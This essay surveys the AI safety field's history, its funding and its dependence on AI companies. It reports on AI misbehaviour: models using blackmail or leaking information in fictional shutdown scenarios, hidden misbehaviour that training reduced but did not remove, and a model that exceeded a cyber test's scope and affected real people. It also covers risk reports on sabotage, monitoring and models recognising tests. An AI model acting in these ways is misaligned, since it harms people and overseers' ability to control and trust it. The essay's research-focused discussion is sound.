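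### The founding question returns

By mid-2026 governments had committed roughly $340 million to AI safety, again counting announced budgets. The field has also attracted students. Transformer reports that applications to the MATS training programme rose about twentyfold in three years. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher, told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of the field as they would be of someone recruiting for a religion, but that it is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

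More of the research is again about deception and loss of control. In June 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that models from several developers sometimes used blackmail or leaked information in fictional scenarios where they faced being shut down. That September OpenAI and Apollo Research, a non-profit, reported that a training method made hidden misbehaviour about thirty times rarer but did not eliminate it.

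The British institute kept working on the subject under its new name. In August 2026 it reported on a cyber skills test in which it had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left the test connected to the internet, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. The institute and the company each published an investigation of the model's behaviour, a subject that few government offices would have thought worth investigating in 2016.

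Companies now also publish arguments about whether their own models might turn against them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own as "very low, but not fully negligible". In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, published the assessment as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

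Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) spends more than sixty pages on misalignment. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour. If those arguments fail, it relies on monitoring and other safeguards to catch much of the harm. It also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence than it seems.

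Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked this argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put much less weight on the models' training or on Anthropic's safeguards. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

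So the field has returned to its founding question, which now receives public funding and outside review and is covered in company documents. The assurance is weak, though. It rests on the models' limited ability, so it will weaken further as they improve unless somebody finds a better argument.

The entry view also requires that the people who returned to the founding question were newcomers to the field, and the evidence for this is mixed. Samuel Bowman, who led the 2025 report, fits well because he was an academic known for standard tests of language understanding before he turned to alignment. METR fits less well because it began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had written about AI risk before he co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. People like him never left the founding question, and may have needed the translated problems mainly to make their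 colleagues comfortable.

### What changed researchers' minds

David Krueger recalls telling strangers at conferences around 2016 that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would say that was cool and tell him about their work on computer vision. He thinks *Concrete Problems* and the first safety workshop at a leading machine learning conference gave the subject some legitimacy, and people mocked him less, but they didn't become worried. In his account, it took large language models to show most of the field that the problems were real.

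Nicholas Carlini tells a similar story about himself in *machines of ruthless efficiency*. He represented Google at a dinner that OpenAI held to discuss its new language model GPT-2, and went to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no damage, but he now says he was right for the wrong reasons, because the model was not capable enough to hurt anyone. The people who expected later tools to be dangerous had the better argument, which he recognized only after those tools appeared.

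Even people who accept the argument may not act on it. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who in 2022 read Yudkowsky's case for expecting disaster, found it intellectually convincing and did little about it. A 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face made the danger feel real to them.

These accounts favour the results view, but they all come from people who now take the risk seriously. People who saw the same models and remained unconcerned had less reason to write about it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most important converts, is also an exception. According to Krueger, he moved quite early, well before ChatGPT, from calling the worry nonsense to calling it valid but not urgent. Argument seems to have been enough to persuade him of that much.

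### The warning from ape language

Striking results can also persuade people of things that aren't true. In the 1970s several teams taught apes to sign and reported that the apes were forming sentences. The teachers were sincere and fond of the animals. But Herbert Terrace, who had trained a chimpanzee called Nim, reviewed his videotapes and concluded in 1979 that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers.

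In 2025 researchers warned that work on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate, could go the same way. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they pointed out that a small, overlapping set of authors from one close community writes most of the papers, and that people who already fear rogue AI may read too much into odd behaviour. They wanted stricter methods because they took the risk seriously.

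Wang and colleagues show how easily a small sample of models can produce an apparent pattern in this kind of research. Across seven models, recognising safe behaviour and refusing harmful tasks had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

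The British incident is harder to explain away than a chimpanzee's signs, because it happened in a test of cyber skills and not in a story written to tempt the model. The model's actions and their effects on real people are also on record. Why it took those actions is still open to interpretation, and interpretation is where Terrace's colleagues went wrong. Believers and sceptics could remedy this by agreeing in advance on the next test of scheming, as they did for the large replication of Bem's experiment.

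### Is the field too closed?

The warning about scheming is part of a wider complaint that AI safety researchers mostly talk to one another. Krueger once asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues. According to Transformer, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. The first answer more or less confirms the complaint. This isolation also wastes effort, since some language researchers complain that newcomers keep rediscovering methods already in the literature.

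Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured one part of this separation. They collected 6,442 conference papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within one field. Five percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between the two fields. But of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had used the vocabulary of both, which suggests that at least some researchers read work from the other field. The study also covers only safety and ethics, so it doesn't measure how separate safety is from the rest of science.

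The usual defence of publishing before peer review is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere, and even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. These are good reasons to publish first and seek review afterwards, but they don't justify seeking comments only from friends, because a stranger can read a blog post just as quickly.

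The field shows signs of opening up anyway. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety papers have become more similar to ethics papers over the years, although they suspect that AI writing tools may be making everybody's abstracts sound alike.

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley, who study how societies handle new technology, think an even wider range of people should be involved. Maynard helped lead the American government's work on nanotechnology's risks, and in The Conversation the two argue that nanotechnology escaped a public backlash because its promoters brought in critics, educators, activists and other people who knew little about the technical details. By comparison, they say, officials making AI policy have listened mostly to company heads and technical experts.

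They are probably right that outsiders can judge what a technology would do to them without knowing how it works. But they count nanotechnology as a success because the industry thrived. The danger that first alarmed people, self-replicating machines, never arrived because nobody could build one, so nanotechnology's regulators never faced the test that worries AI safety researchers. Broadening the discussion may also stretch the word "safety" further.

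### How AI safety differs from the precedents

AI safety researchers want to prevent something, whereas Drexler wanted a machine and SETI researchers want a signal. If AI safety researchers succeed, sceptics will be able to say that there was never any danger. The one result that would convince everybody is a catastrophe. So the results view may describe how scientists change their minds and still be terrible advice for AI safety, unless smaller accidents come first and people take them seriously.

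The field also depends heavily on the companies it studies, which employ many of its researchers, pay for much of the work and decide what outsiders may see. NASA paid for exobiology but didn't own what exobiologists studied. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for publishing claims about AI's benefits than about its drawbacks.

METR's reviews show how much an outsider can establish under these conditions. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but didn't. It gave METR much more access for this review, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it has used such freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated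 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Readers can learn that the reviewers disagree with the company, but often not enough to tell who is right.

The last difference is time. Researchers spent decades on the correlates of consciousness before some returned to experience itself, and nothing terrible happened in the meantime. AI safety researchers may not have decades, particularly if AI systems are already speeding up the development of their successors. The limits on models' abilities that reassured Jurkovic and colleagues may not last long, because every large AI company is trying to make its models more capable.
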